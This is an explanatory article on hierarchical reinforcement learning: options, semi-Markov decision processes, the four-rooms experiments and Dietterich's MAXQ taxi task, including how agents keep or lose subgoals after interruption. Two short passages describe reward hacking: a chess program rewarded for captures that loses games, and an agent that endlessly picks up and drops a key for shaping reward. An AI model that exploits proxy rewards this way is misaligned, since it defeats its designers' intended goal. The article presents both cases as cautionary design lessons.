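# Hierarchical goals and temporal abstraction in reinforcement learning agents

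## What it means for an agent to have a goal made of subgoals

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent acts on more than one timescale. It first picks a subgoal, or intermediate aim, and then takes a series of small actions to achieve it. Similarly, a person might decide to catch a train and keep to that decision through hundreds of steps and turns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, traces the research to four proposals published between 1993 and 2000: feudal reinforcement learning, hierarchical abstract machines, MAXQ and options. All four use temporal abstraction, which means treating a course of action that lasts many steps as a single choice.

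A small task can introduce the terms. An agent stands in a grid of squares. A wall with a locked door divides the grid into two rooms, with the key in the first room and the exit in the second. The agent moves one square north, south, east or west at a time, picks up the key by stepping on it, and opens the door by walking into it with the key. Researchers use a similar task, the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, as a standard test. Its grids range from 5 by 5 to 16 by 16, and turning, walking, picking up and opening are separate actions. The agent earns nothing until it reaches the goal square, when it scores 1 minus a penalty of up to 0.9 for the time it took. If time runs out first, it scores zero.

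### The terms

The usual formal description comes from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $S_t$, which describes its situation, and takes an action $A_t$. The environment responds with a new state $S_{t+1}$ and a number $R_{t+1}$, the reward. A Markov decision process consists of the possible states, actions and rewards, together with a function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ with reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

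That function uses nothing earlier than the present state, so the state has to contain everything from the past that matters for the future. In the key task, the state must include whether the agent holds the key and whether the door is open, as well as the agent's square. On the square in front of the locked door, for example, the agent should walk on if it has the key and turn back if it doesn't.

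A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that makes the expected return as large as possible, where the return is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

and the discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the exit pays 1 and the agent reaches it on the thirtieth move, that reward is worth about 0.05 at the start when $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 0.75 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The value function $v_\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows $\pi$ from there on. Values obey a simple relation: the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state.

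In this formalism, a goal is whatever the reward measures. Sutton and Barto call this the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. They also warn designers against rewarding subgoals, because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

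Designers still reward subgoals when the real reward is too rare. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) describes a version of the key task with rewards of 0.2 for the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for the exit, plus small bonuses for moving towards the current target. In a careless variant that rewarded every pickup with 0.2, let the agent drop the key and had no time limit, picking up and dropping the key forever would yield a discounted return of about 10 at $\gamma = 0.99$, compared with 1 for the exit.

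A hierarchical agent represents its subgoals internally, and the task's reward can stay unchanged. Its high-level policy chooses a subgoal, such as reaching the key, and its low-level policy then chooses primitive actions, which each last one time step. A low-level policy that takes the subgoal as an input, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, is called a goal-conditioned policy. In the options framework, the high-level policy instead chooses an option, a course of action defined by where it may start, how it selects actions and when it ends. Reaching the key can still produce a reward, but this reward is an internal signal that trains only the low-level policy. The high-level policy still learns from the reward at the exit.

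Behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent has subgoals. Once it has learned the task well, a flat agent, which chooses only primitive actions, will walk to the key, then to the door, then to the exit, just as a hierarchical agent does. An observer might well credit both with the same subgoals, even though the flat agent's policy is a single mapping from states to moves and its designers put nothing into it that represents "reach the key".

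### Thirty moves or three decisions

Suppose the shortest way out takes 30 moves: ten to the key, ten to the door and ten to the exit. With four actions at each step, there are $4^{30}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{18}$. A computer that tried a million per second would need more than 36,000 years to try them all. If the agent instead has eight subgoals (the key, the door, the exit and five other landmarks) and a low-level policy that reliably reaches each one, there are $8^3 = 512$ sequences of three subgoals, and one of these is key, door, exit.

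*Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general argument. The probability of finding a reward by chance falls exponentially with the length $T$ of the task, and a high-level policy that decides once every $K$ steps faces a task of length $T/K$. Here, the high-level policy makes 3 decisions instead of 30.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the flat agent, because many of those $10^{18}$ sequences succeed. If each leg of the trip runs five squares north and five east over open floor, there are 252 shortest routes per leg and about 16 million for the whole trip, so a random walk of 30 moves gets out roughly once in 72 billion tries. The hierarchical agent also has to learn its low-level policies. A random walk of ten moves completes one such leg about once in 4,200 tries, so finding a route to each of eight landmarks, from one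 starting square each, takes about 33,000 tries before the agent starts on the 512 landmark sequences. It still needs far fewer tries than the flat agent, because each extra step in a long search multiplies the number of tries, while each extra short search only adds to it.

An agent that pursues a goal through subgoals needs the right subgoals. If the goal is to open a locked door and getting the key isn't one of the subgoals, the agent can't open the door unless it happens to walk over the key on its way to something else. The agent also needs some signal that it has reached each subgoal, and each low-level policy has to work from wherever the previous one stopped.

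The numbers also apply only to blind search, which is just one part of learning. Even the 16-by-16 grid has at most 1,024 states in this simplified version (256 squares, with or without the key, door open or locked), and a flat agent can keep a table of values for all of them. After a few successes, the table starts to guide the agent toward the goal. A good list of subgoals helps most before the first success, when every entry in the table is the same.

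### What hierarchy gains and what it costs

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a long overview of the field, groups the claimed benefits of hierarchy by the problem each one eases, starting with exploration. An agent that commits to reaching a distant landmark covers much more ground than one that picks a new random direction at every step and mostly stays near its starting square.

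Subgoals also help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which decisions led to a result. The simplest learning methods update each state's value from the value of the next state, so the first success changes only the value of the square before the exit, and the second also changes the square before that. The start of a 30-move route is therefore updated only after about thirty successes, but if subgoals reduce the route to three decisions, it takes three.

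An agent can transfer the skills it learns for subgoals to new tasks. A policy for reaching the door, for example, still works when the next task puts the exit somewhere else. Subgoals also make planning more reliable. If the agent can predict where "go to the key" will leave it, it can plan the whole task with three predictions instead of one for each of thirty moves, so errors have fewer chances to compound. Some methods also produce plans that are easier to interpret, since a person can check "key, door, exit" far more easily than a list of thirty compass directions.

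There is some dispute about how much of this shows up in experiments. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) separated exploration from hierarchy's other possible benefits by training a flat "shadow" agent on the experience that a hierarchical agent had collected. With that experience and multi-step updates, the flat agent recovered most of the advantage in training. Hierarchy had a stronger effect on exploration, though this did not fully explain why hierarchical agents solved tasks on which flat ones made no progress.

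*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) provides later evidence from a setting where exploration cannot be the explanation, because the agents learned offline from fixed records of behaviour. They had up to a billion recorded steps for each of four hard simulated robot tasks. None of four standard flat methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely at the hardest, which involved moving a set of cubes into place. This was partly because each value estimate depends on the next, so errors build up over a long task. Park and colleagues showed this on an artificial combination lock with up to 4,096 positions, where one wrong action sends the agent back to the beginning. A learner that updated its values from one step ahead made much larger errors than one that updated from 64 steps ahead.

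That remedy needs no subgoals, and it helped a flat agent a great deal on many of the robot tasks, which fits the 2019 result. On the cubes, however, a flat policy failed, and splitting it into a high and a low level brought some success. Only the method that combined the split policy with the longer updates made real progress on all four tasks, and even it did not master them all. So hierarchy seems to add something beyond better exploration, at least on the hardest tasks, but a good part of what people credit to it comes from shortening the horizon, which flat agents can also do. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) proposes a hierarchical method but acknowledges that, in practice, flat methods are still by far the most common choice when agents learn by acting.

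Hierarchy can never raise the best achievable return, because in any Markov decision process some policy over primitive actions is optimal. A fixed set of subgoals can lower it. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which saves the agent from learning the motor control but fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. The designer can let the high-level policy choose primitive actions as well as subgoals, which makes the best behaviour achievable again but adds options to every decision.

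A badly matched hierarchy also slows learning. If most of the eight landmarks were in dead ends, the agent would spend most of its time walking into dead ends. When nobody supplies the subgoals, the agent has to discover them, which can take more experience and computation than solving the task without a hierarchy. Klissarov and colleagues expect discovery to be worthwhile mainly when the agent can reuse its subgoals across many tasks, or can draw on existing data or models to find them.

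### Dropping a subgoal, suspending a task, changing a task

Temporal abstraction depends on the agent committing to an option, but that commitment is also a risk. Under call-and-return execution, the most common approach, an option runs until its own termination condition is met, even if the world changes. If an agent walking to a key sees that the door is already open, it should stop going for the key and head for the exit. The options literature, including Klissarov and colleagues, calls this interruption. *Reconsideration* is a better word because the agent makes the decision itself and still has the goal of getting out.

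People also use "interruption" for two events that come from outside the agent. Someone may switch the agent off between the key and the door and switch it on again an hour later, which suspends the task without changing it. Or someone may change the task halfway, so that the agent must now bring the key back to its starting square. The agent should keep its old goal after a suspension but drop it after a change of task. Goal persistence, in the useful sense, means keeping a goal and the progress made on it until the agent achieves it or has good reason to give it up.

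After an interruption, an agent may still have its goal, the progress it made towards that goal, or its readiness to resume, and it can lose one of these while keeping another. If somebody takes away the agent's key during the interruption, the agent keeps its goal but loses its progress. An agent may also keep both but hesitate before resuming. Psychologists call this delay the resumption lag and measure it from the end of the interruption to the first action on the original task.

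It is easier to compare agents as different as a gridworld learner, a person and a language model if we ask the same questions of each: what holds the goal, what ends its pursuit, and what survives an interruption? In the key task, training builds the flat agent's goal into its policy, and the pursuit ends when the agent reaches the exit or time runs out. Progress is stored in the state of the world, as a key in the agent's hand or an open door, and the policy chooses each move from that state. The agent therefore makes the right move immediately after an interruption. If the task changes, the agent keeps walking to the old exit until it has learned a new policy.

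The hierarchical agent also stores the subgoal it is currently pursuing. A termination condition, which gives the probability that an option ends in each state, normally determines when this record is cleared, though reconsideration or an outside event may clear it sooner. If the subgoal has a fixed time limit, the agent must also remember how many steps it has used. If a suspension erases the record, the high-level policy has to choose again from the current state, which has very little effect on a well-trained agent's performance. Keeping the record can do more harm. For example, if somebody unlocks the door and takes the key during the pause, an agent that resumes with "reach the key" still in memory will head for the key even though it no longer needs it.

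## Options in the four-rooms gridworld

The options framework gives the simplest formal account of how an agent keeps track of its current subgoal. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proposed options in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, where they looked for the smallest extension of ordinary reinforcement learning that would let an agent choose courses of action lasting many steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes options as still the most widely used formalism for such actions.

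The main example in "Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs" (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) is a gridworld with four rooms, joined by four hallways that are each one square wide. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. The discount rate $\gamma$ is 0.9.

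### The three parts of an option

An option consists of an initiation set $I$, a policy $\pi$ and a termination condition $\beta$. The initiation set contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy gives the probability of each primitive action while the option runs. After each action, the option ends with probability $\beta(s)$, where $s$ is the state the agent has reached. For an "open the door" option, the initiation set might be the states where a door is present, the policy would be to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the termination condition would be that the door is open.

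Sutton and colleagues gave the agent eight predefined hallway options, two for each room. Each option follows a shortest path to one of the room's two hallways while minimizing the chance of entering the other. The agent can start it from any square in the room or from the other hallway. The termination condition is 0 inside the room and 1 everywhere else, so the option ends as soon as the agent leaves the room, even through the wrong hallway. The agent then chooses again from its new location.

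A primitive action is also an option. "Move left" can start wherever moving left is possible, has a policy that always picks left, and has $\beta(s) = 1$ in every state, so it ends after one step. The agent can therefore choose from a single list of both one-step moves and trips across a room.

An option is Markov if $\pi$ and $\beta$ depend only on the current state. Markov options can't have a time limit, because the current square doesn't show how long the option has been running. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allowed semi-Markov options, whose $\pi$ and $\beta$ can depend on everything that has happened since the option began. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a Markov option can instead end with probability 1/20 at every step, so that it lasts 20 steps on average.

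The definition has hardly changed since 1999. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses the same three parts. Many methods simplify it by letting every option start in any state, as *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) does.

### Why options produce a semi-Markov decision process

The high-level policy $\mu(o \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing option $o$ in state $s$. Under call-and-return execution, the agent uses $\mu$ to choose a new option only when the current one ends, so the time between high-level decisions varies.

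A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) is a decision process with jumps of this kind. It is defined by a set of states, a set of actions, the expected discounted reward for each action in each state, and the joint probability of where the action will end and how long it will take. Sutton and colleagues showed that any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options is an SMDP if the agent runs every option to its end. This is because the environment's next state depends only on the present state and action, and an option uses no information from before it started. The starting state and the chosen option therefore determine the probabilities of everything that happens until the option ends.

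This result lets researchers apply existing SMDP planning and learning methods, along with their convergence guarantees. The guarantees cover only the best behaviour achievable with the given options. They also require the options to stay fixed, so they don't directly apply while an agent is still changing them.

To plan with an option, the agent needs a model of what the option does. The first part of the model predicts the reward collected along the way:

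$$r_s^o = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}\right]$$

The option starts in state $s$ at time $t$ and ends $k$ steps later, where $k$ is random. The second part predicts where the option will end:

$$p_{ss'}^o = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, p(s', k)$$

Here, $p(s', k)$ is the probability that the option ends in state $s'$ after exactly $k$ steps. The sum discounts each of these probabilities according to the number of steps. Suppose an option always reaches its hallway, taking five steps half the time and seven steps the other half. Then $p_{ss'}^o$ is $0.5 \times 0.9^5 + 0.5 \times 0.9^7$, or about 0.53. Without discounting, it would be 1.

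The value of a state can then be written in terms of the states where options end. If $V^*_O(s)$ is the best return the agent can expect from $s$ using only the options in a set $O$, then

$$V^*_O(s) = \max_{o} \left[ r_s^o + \sum_{s'} p_{ss'}^o \, V^*_O(s') \right]$$

where the maximum is over the options that can start in $s$. This is a Bellman equation, the same relation between neighbouring values that holds for primitive actions, except that the neighbours may now be many steps away. It needs no separate $\gamma$, because $p_{ss'}^o$ already includes the discount.

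If the option models are correct, the agent will on average achieve the values it planned for. Sutton and colleagues contrast this with planning methods that group states together, which can't generally guarantee this even when their models are correct. A recent example of planning with models of extended behaviour is *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026), which describes its method as planning over options that end after a random number of steps.

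### Planning room by room

In the first planning experiment, the goal was a hallway square labelled G1. The goal had a value of 1, every other state started with a value of 0, and there were no other rewards. The agent had correct models of its options and planned by value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates the value of every state using the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

With primitive actions, accurate values spread from the goal one square per iteration, so after two iterations most states still had a value of zero. With hallway options alone, the first iteration gave accurate values to every state in the rooms next to the goal, and the second did the same for the rest of the grid. The values still changed slightly after that, but the agent already had a complete and optimal policy.

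Each iteration also required less computation. In any state, the agent considered only two hallway options with two likely endings each, so it had 4 terms to add up, compared with 16 for four primitive actions with four possible outcomes each.

This was an easy case because some of the options already led to the goal. In the second experiment, the goal, G2, was inside a room. Hallway options alone could not fully solve this task because none of them ends at G2, so Sutton and colleagues let the agent plan with both hallway options and primitive actions.

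For two iterations the values spread one square at a time, as they would for a flat agent. They then reached a hallway and, from the third iteration, spread from room to room. By the fourth, the values were close to correct everywhere, whereas with primitive actions alone only states within three steps of the goal would have had values above zero. The hallway options briefly gave one corner of the goal's room a value based on going up to the hallway and then back down to the goal. Because primitive actions were also available, the next iteration replaced this with the value of a more direct route.

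Hauskrecht and others, cited by Sutton and colleagues, found that adding multi-step options may also slow planning by value iteration when the initial values are too high.

### Learning which option to choose

An agent without models can learn the value of each option by trying it. The method is called SMDP Q-learning, and it keeps an estimate $Q(s,o)$ of the return from starting option $o$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards. When the option ends in state $s'$ after $k$ steps, the agent updates the estimate:

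$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the discounted reward collected while the option ran, and the maximum is the value of the best option available where it ended. The term $\gamma^k$ discounts that value over the $k$ steps the option took. The sum of the reward and the discounted value is a new estimate of the option's value, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$ and an option takes six steps, collects no reward and ends in a hallway with a value of 0.5, the new estimate is $0.9^6 \times 0.5$, or about 0.27. With a step size of 1/8, an old estimate of 0 rises to about 0.03.

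Sutton and colleagues tested this with the agent starting in the upper-left corner and choosing a random option 10% of the time. With hallway options, it reached the goal much faster than with primitive actions alone, even in the first episode. When the goal was G1, this advantage lasted throughout the experiment. When the goal was G2, the agent with only hallway options did worst in the long run, because it could reach G2 only by chance while travelling between hallways. Adding primitive actions solved that problem, but the advantage over primitive actions alone was smaller than with G1.

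Later experiments show how much the effect of options on learning speed depends on the details of the setup. *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) used the same 104-state layout, but made moves somewhat more reliable and put the goal near the lower-right corner. The agent had four options, one for each doorway, which it could start from almost anywhere. It learned more slowly than a flat agent. Until it first found the goal, it had no reason to prefer any choice, so it chose at random, and each option it picked took it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal.

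The two results are compatible because options help an agent explore when they end near somewhere useful, but can otherwise undo its progress. In the 1999 experiment, G2 was only two steps from a hallway, so travelling between hallways kept bringing the agent close to it. When Jong and colleagues made the options unavailable in the goal's room, their agent learned faster than the flat one. An agent that used only options in the other three rooms and only primitive actions in the goal's room also learned very quickly, because it mostly had to learn about the 24 states in and around that room.

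Jong and colleagues also questioned how much credit options deserve. In one test, an agent gained options after 20 episodes, with policies learned by replaying its stored experience. It improved markedly, but so did an agent that replayed the same experience without creating any options. In another test, every agent started with high estimates for all choices, which led it to try them all. Options then made no difference to learning speed, even when one of them led straight to the goal.

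### Learning about options without running them

SMDP Q-learning wastes much of the agent's experience. If an option runs for ten steps, the agent makes one update, for the state where the option started. A Markov option behaves the same way however long it has been running, so each of the ten states could have been a starting point. A different option might also have made some of the same moves.

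Intra-option learning uses these fragments. After every primitive action, the agent updates the value of each option whose policy would have chosen that action, even if it was running another option or none at all:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, U(s',o) - Q(s,o)\right]$$

$$U(s',o) = \big(1-\beta(s')\big)\,Q(s',o) + \beta(s') \max_{o'} Q(s',o')$$

$U(s',o)$ is the value of arriving in $s'$ with option $o$ running. The first term is the value of continuing the option, weighted by the probability $1-\beta(s')$ that it continues. The second is the value of the best option available in $s'$, weighted by the probability $\beta(s')$ that $o$ ends there. The agent never has to wait for an option to finish before updating its values, because it uses its estimate for $s'$ in place of the return from the remaining steps.

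Sutton and colleagues tested intra-option Q-learning on an agent that chose only primitive actions, all at random. The agent never ran a hallway option, but its estimates of the options' values approached the correct ones. SMDP Q-learning would have learned nothing about those options. Sutton and colleagues also proved that intra-option Q-learning converges to the optimal values for Markov options with deterministic policies, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

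Intra-option learning also helps when the agent runs its options. In *Intra-Option Learning about Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Precup and Singh compared it with SMDP Q-learning and with a variant that also updated the primitive actions taken during each option. Intra-option learning reached accurate values fastest. A similar method, which learns option models from fragments of an option's execution, was also faster than one that waits for each option to end.

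In *Flexible Option Learning*, Klissarov and Precup observe that, despite these results, many later systems update only the option that is running. They extend intra-option learning to deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks replace tables of values.

### Training an option to reach a subgoal

The hallway options so far came with finished policies, but Sutton and colleagues also showed how an agent can learn these policies. The designer chooses a set of states $G$ where the option must end and gives each one a subgoal value $g(s)$ for how desirable it is to end there. For a hallway option, the target hallway gets 1, while the other hallway and all other states outside the room get 0.

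The agent then learns values for primitive actions within this smaller task. While the agent stays outside $G$, the update is ordinary Q-learning. When an action takes it into $G$, the subgoal value replaces the value of the next state:

$$Q_g(s,a) \leftarrow Q_g(s,a) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, g(s') - Q_g(s,a)\right]$$

If moves never slipped, a square three steps from the target hallway would have a value of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, and a square two steps away would have a value of 0.81. Choosing the action with the highest value would therefore lead the agent along a shortest path. Leaving by the wrong hallway ends the option with no reward, so the agent also learns to avoid it.

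The agent can learn about several subgoals from the same experience. In the four-rooms test, the agent moved at random, with no overall goal and no reward from the environment, and learned the values for all eight hallway options.

The designer still had to know that hallways make good subgoals. Bacon and colleagues later trained options on the overall task's reward, without specifying subgoals. In four rooms, their options tended to end near doorways. When they moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, their agent recovered faster than two flat agents. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) searched for options that reduce the work of planning, and in a variant of four rooms it also found options that seem to end at room entrances.

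Choosing subgoals is much harder in larger environments. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had rarely used temporal abstraction, even though its theory was well developed. They attributed this partly to the immense number of possible options and partly to discovery methods that don't account for how the agent will use the option models in planning.

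### The active option as a stored goal

Suppose the agent is in the middle of a room with one hallway to its right and another below. It moves right if it is running the option for the first hallway, and down if it is running the option for the second. An observer who knows the agent's location and all of its policies therefore can't predict its next move without also knowing which option it is running.

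Markov options and a Markov high-level policy can produce behaviour that isn't Markov in the state alone, because the agent's actions also depend on which option it is executing. The environment is still Markov.

Adding the active option to the description makes the behaviour Markov again. If the agent is in state $s$ running option $o$, Bacon and colleagues give the probability that it will next be in state $s'$ running option $o'$ as

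$$P(s',o' \mid s,o) = \sum_a \pi_o(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s,a)\Big[\big(1-\beta_o(s')\big)\mathbf{1}_{o'=o} + \beta_o(s')\,\mu(o' \mid s')\Big]$$

The option's policy picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The bracket covers the two things that can then happen to the stored option. With probability $1-\beta_o(s')$ the agent keeps it. With probability $\beta_o(s')$ the option ends, and the high-level policy chooses which option to store next. The symbol $\mathbf{1}_{o'=o}$ is 1 if the new option is the same as the old one and 0 otherwise.

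This stored variable is the simplest formal version of holding a goal. It affects what the agent does, stays the same while the agent's surroundings change, and has a rule for when it ends. Only two hallway options can run inside any one room, so given the agent's square, one bit is enough to specify which hallway it is heading for.

The variable shows that the agent is heading for the right-hand hallway, but not that the final goal is G2 or why this hallway is on the way there. The agent's knowledge of the final goal is built into its option values, which it learned or calculated for that task.

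### What happens if the active option is erased

If an agent has accurate option values and always picks the option with the highest value, it loses nothing when its active option is erased halfway across a room and it has to choose again. Continuing with the old option $o$ is worth $Q^*_O(s,o)$, and choosing again is worth the maximum of $Q^*_O(s,o')$ over all available options. The maximum can't be lower because the old option is still available. The theorem by Sutton and colleagues on when an agent should drop an option early is based on the same comparison.

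Erasing the agent's choice of hallway does more harm before the agent has learned good values. In a corridor where moves never slip and there is a hallway five steps away in each direction, an untrained agent that picks one hallway at random and keeps to its choice gets there in five steps. If it picks again at random after every step, it wanders back and forth and needs 25 steps on average.

An interruption may make the agent lose track of how long a semi-Markov option has been running, as well as which option it was. If the option has a time limit of 20 steps and an interruption resets its step count every 15, the agent could keep trying to reach a blocked hallway indefinitely.

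Hierarchical agents trained on fixed datasets to reach given goals typically choose a new option at every step (Wibault, Goldie and colleagues, 2026, *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*), so they need no termination condition. They still differ from flat agents because the low-level policy aims for a nearby subgoal instead of a distant goal. The high-level policy computes this subgoal at each step from the current state and the final goal, so the agent must retain the final goal between steps but not the subgoal.

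All of this assumes that the agent can see everything it needs, but *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Memoryless Options and Option-Observation Initiation Sets* (Steckelmacher, Roijers and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that can't. The robot has to fetch objects one at a time from two terminals and bring them back to a base. A code on each terminal shows whether it is full or empty, but the robot can read the code only from close by. It earns 2 points for reaching a full terminal and loses 2 for reaching an empty one. Each trip takes almost a hundred primitive actions, and back at the base the robot has to remember where it has been and what it found there.

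With standard options, the robot couldn't learn the task. Each option ended with its trip, and the high-level policy then received only an observation of the base. Steckelmacher and colleagues changed the initiation sets so that the options available at each decision depended on which option had just ended. The robot had four options for returning to base, all with the same movements. Two could follow a visit to the green terminal and two a visit to the blue one. Within each pair, the robot learned to record whether the terminal had been full by choosing one option or the other. In a simulator that they had checked against the real robot, it matched a policy designed by an expert. An agent with a recurrent neural network for memory needed more than twice as many episodes.

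This robot's only record of what it has seen is the name of its active option. If it lost that record on the way back, it could still drive to the base, but it would then have to guess where to go next.

In a longer task, the agent may need to know which subgoals it has already achieved, and the active option alone doesn't record this. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) keeps this information in a separate memory, a small state machine that changes state when the agent achieves a subgoal. The agent chooses its options based on the machine's current state, so if it loses the active option but keeps this memory, it can still work out what to do next.

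## Nested subtasks in the taxi problem

The hallway options in four rooms form a single layer. The agent chooses an option, and the option's policy determines the moves. Many tasks have more layers. To deliver a passenger, a taxi must collect the passenger. To do that, it must drive to the passenger's location, which takes a series of moves. Dietterich (2000) used this example in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* to introduce MAXQ, a method in which subtasks can call other subtasks.

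The taxi drives around a 5-by-5 grid with four marked squares: R, G, B and Y. A passenger waits at one of them and wants to go to one of them. The taxi's six primitive actions are a move in each of the four directions, Pickup and Putdown. It loses 1 point for each action, earns 20 for a delivery, and loses 10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place. There are 500 states, because the taxi can be on 25 squares, the passenger can be in 5 places (the marked squares or the taxi), and there are 4 destinations.

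### The task graph

The programmer decides which subtasks exist and what each one can call. Root, at the top, is the whole task and can call Get or Put. Get can call Navigate or Pickup, and Put can call Navigate or Putdown. Navigate can call the four moves. It takes a target square as a parameter, which Get sets to the passenger's location and Put sets to the destination. The agent therefore learns only once how to drive to each marked square, and uses that skill in both Get and Put.

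The graph doesn't give the order of the calls. The agent has to learn, for example, that Get should call Navigate before Pickup.

Each subtask has a termination condition, a list of the actions and subtasks it can call, and a pseudo-reward for each possible ending. Pseudo-rewards work like the subgoal values for hallway options. Dietterich usually gave a pseudo-reward of 0 to endings that achieve the subgoal and a large penalty, such as −100, to all others. The agent has to learn how to carry out each subtask.

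### Splitting the value of a subtask

Let $V(i,s)$ be the reward that the agent expects to collect from state $s$ until subtask $i$ ends. Suppose that $i$ calls $a$, which runs for $N$ steps and ends in state $s'$. The agent expects to collect $V(a,s)$ while $a$ is running. After that, it is still working on $i$, but from $s'$, so it expects a further $V(i,s')$, discounted over $N$ steps. Averaging over the possible endings gives

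$$V(i,s) = V(a,s) + \sum_{s',N} P(s',N \mid s,a)\,\gamma^N\, V(i,s')$$

Dietterich calls the second term the completion function, $C(i,s,a)$. It is the value of finishing the parent task once the child has ended:

$$V(i,s) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

If $a$ is itself a subtask, its value splits in the same way. The splitting stops at a primitive action, whose value is its expected immediate reward. The agent needs to store only the completion values and the rewards of primitive actions, and can add them to get any other value.

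For example, suppose that the taxi is one square south of R, where the passenger is waiting to go to B, seven moves from R. There is no discounting in this task. The best plan takes ten actions: one move, a pickup, seven moves and a putdown. It therefore earns 20 − 10 = 10 points. MAXQ reaches the same total by adding four numbers:

$$\begin{aligned} V(\text{Root},s) &= V(\text{North},s) + C(\text{Navigate}(R),s,\text{North}) \\ &\quad + C(\text{Get},s,\text{Navigate}(R)) + C(\text{Root},s,\text{Get}) \\ &= -1 + 0 - 1 + 12 = 10 \end{aligned}$$

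The move north has a reward of −1 and completes Navigate, so Navigate adds no further reward. To finish Get, the taxi must still pick up the passenger, for a reward of −1. Finishing Root then takes seven moves and a putdown, for a total reward of −8, and earns 20, which leaves a net reward of 12. If the passenger had a different destination, only the 12 could change.

The agent learns completion values much as it learns option values. When a child ends after $N$ steps, the agent moves its estimate of $C(i,s,a)$ towards $\gamma^N V(i,s')$. It learns two completion functions for each subtask. It uses the first, which includes pseudo-rewards, to make choices inside the subtask. It uses the second, which includes only real rewards, to calculate values for parent subtasks, so that an artificial penalty of −100 doesn't affect those values.

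### What each subtask can ignore

A flat agent needs 3,000 values for this task, one for each of six actions in each of 500 states. MAXQ needs 14,000 if every subtask uses the whole state, but only 632 with state abstraction, in which each subtask ignores the parts of the state that are irrelevant to it.

| Values stored for | Whole state | With state abstraction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rewards of primitive actions | 3,000 | 8 |
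| Completing Navigate | 8,000 | 400 |
| Completing Get | 1,000 | 104 |
| Completing Put | 1,000 | 104 |
| Completing Root | 1,000 | 16 |
| **Total** | **14,000** | **632** |

The largest saving is in Navigate. The best way to drive to R is the same whether or not there is a passenger in the taxi, so Navigate needs only the taxi's square and the target. Four moves, 25 squares and four targets make 400 values. In general, a subtask can safely ignore part of the state if that part doesn't affect its rewards, when it ends, or the part of the state it uses.

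Root needs fewer stored values for a different reason. Wherever the taxi starts, Get always ends with the taxi at the passenger's original location and the passenger on board. The value of completing Root after Get therefore depends only on that location and the destination, which gives 16 combinations. This holds only without discounting, because discounting would make the delivery worth less after a longer drive to the passenger, and the taxi's starting square would matter again. Root needs no completion values for Put, because a successful Put finishes the whole task.

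Dietterich considers a taxi that can run out of fuel, which costs 20 points and ends the trip. Navigate shouldn't need the fuel level, since no move can add fuel. But the penalty arrives during a move, and Navigate can't predict it without the fuel level. Dietterich solves this by having the programmer divide the reward, so that Navigate accounts for the cost of moving and Root accounts for running out of fuel.

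To test how much state abstraction helps, Dietterich made the taxi task harder. Moves went in the intended direction only 80% of the time, and after the taxi had carried the passenger one square, the passenger changed the destination with probability 0.3. Without state abstraction, MAXQ learned more slowly than a flat agent. With it, MAXQ reached the best policy its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 primitive actions, while the flat agent took roughly twice as long to do as well. Without abstraction, MAXQ was also slower than the flat agent on a second navigation task, but with abstraction it was about three times as fast.

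However, the flat agent eventually did better on the taxi task because it could respond as soon as the passenger changed the destination. The MAXQ agent was already running Navigate with the old destination as its target, and Navigate doesn't use information about the passenger. Under call-and-return execution, the taxi had to finish driving to the old destination before Put could send it to the new one.

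### When a subtask succeeds at the task's expense

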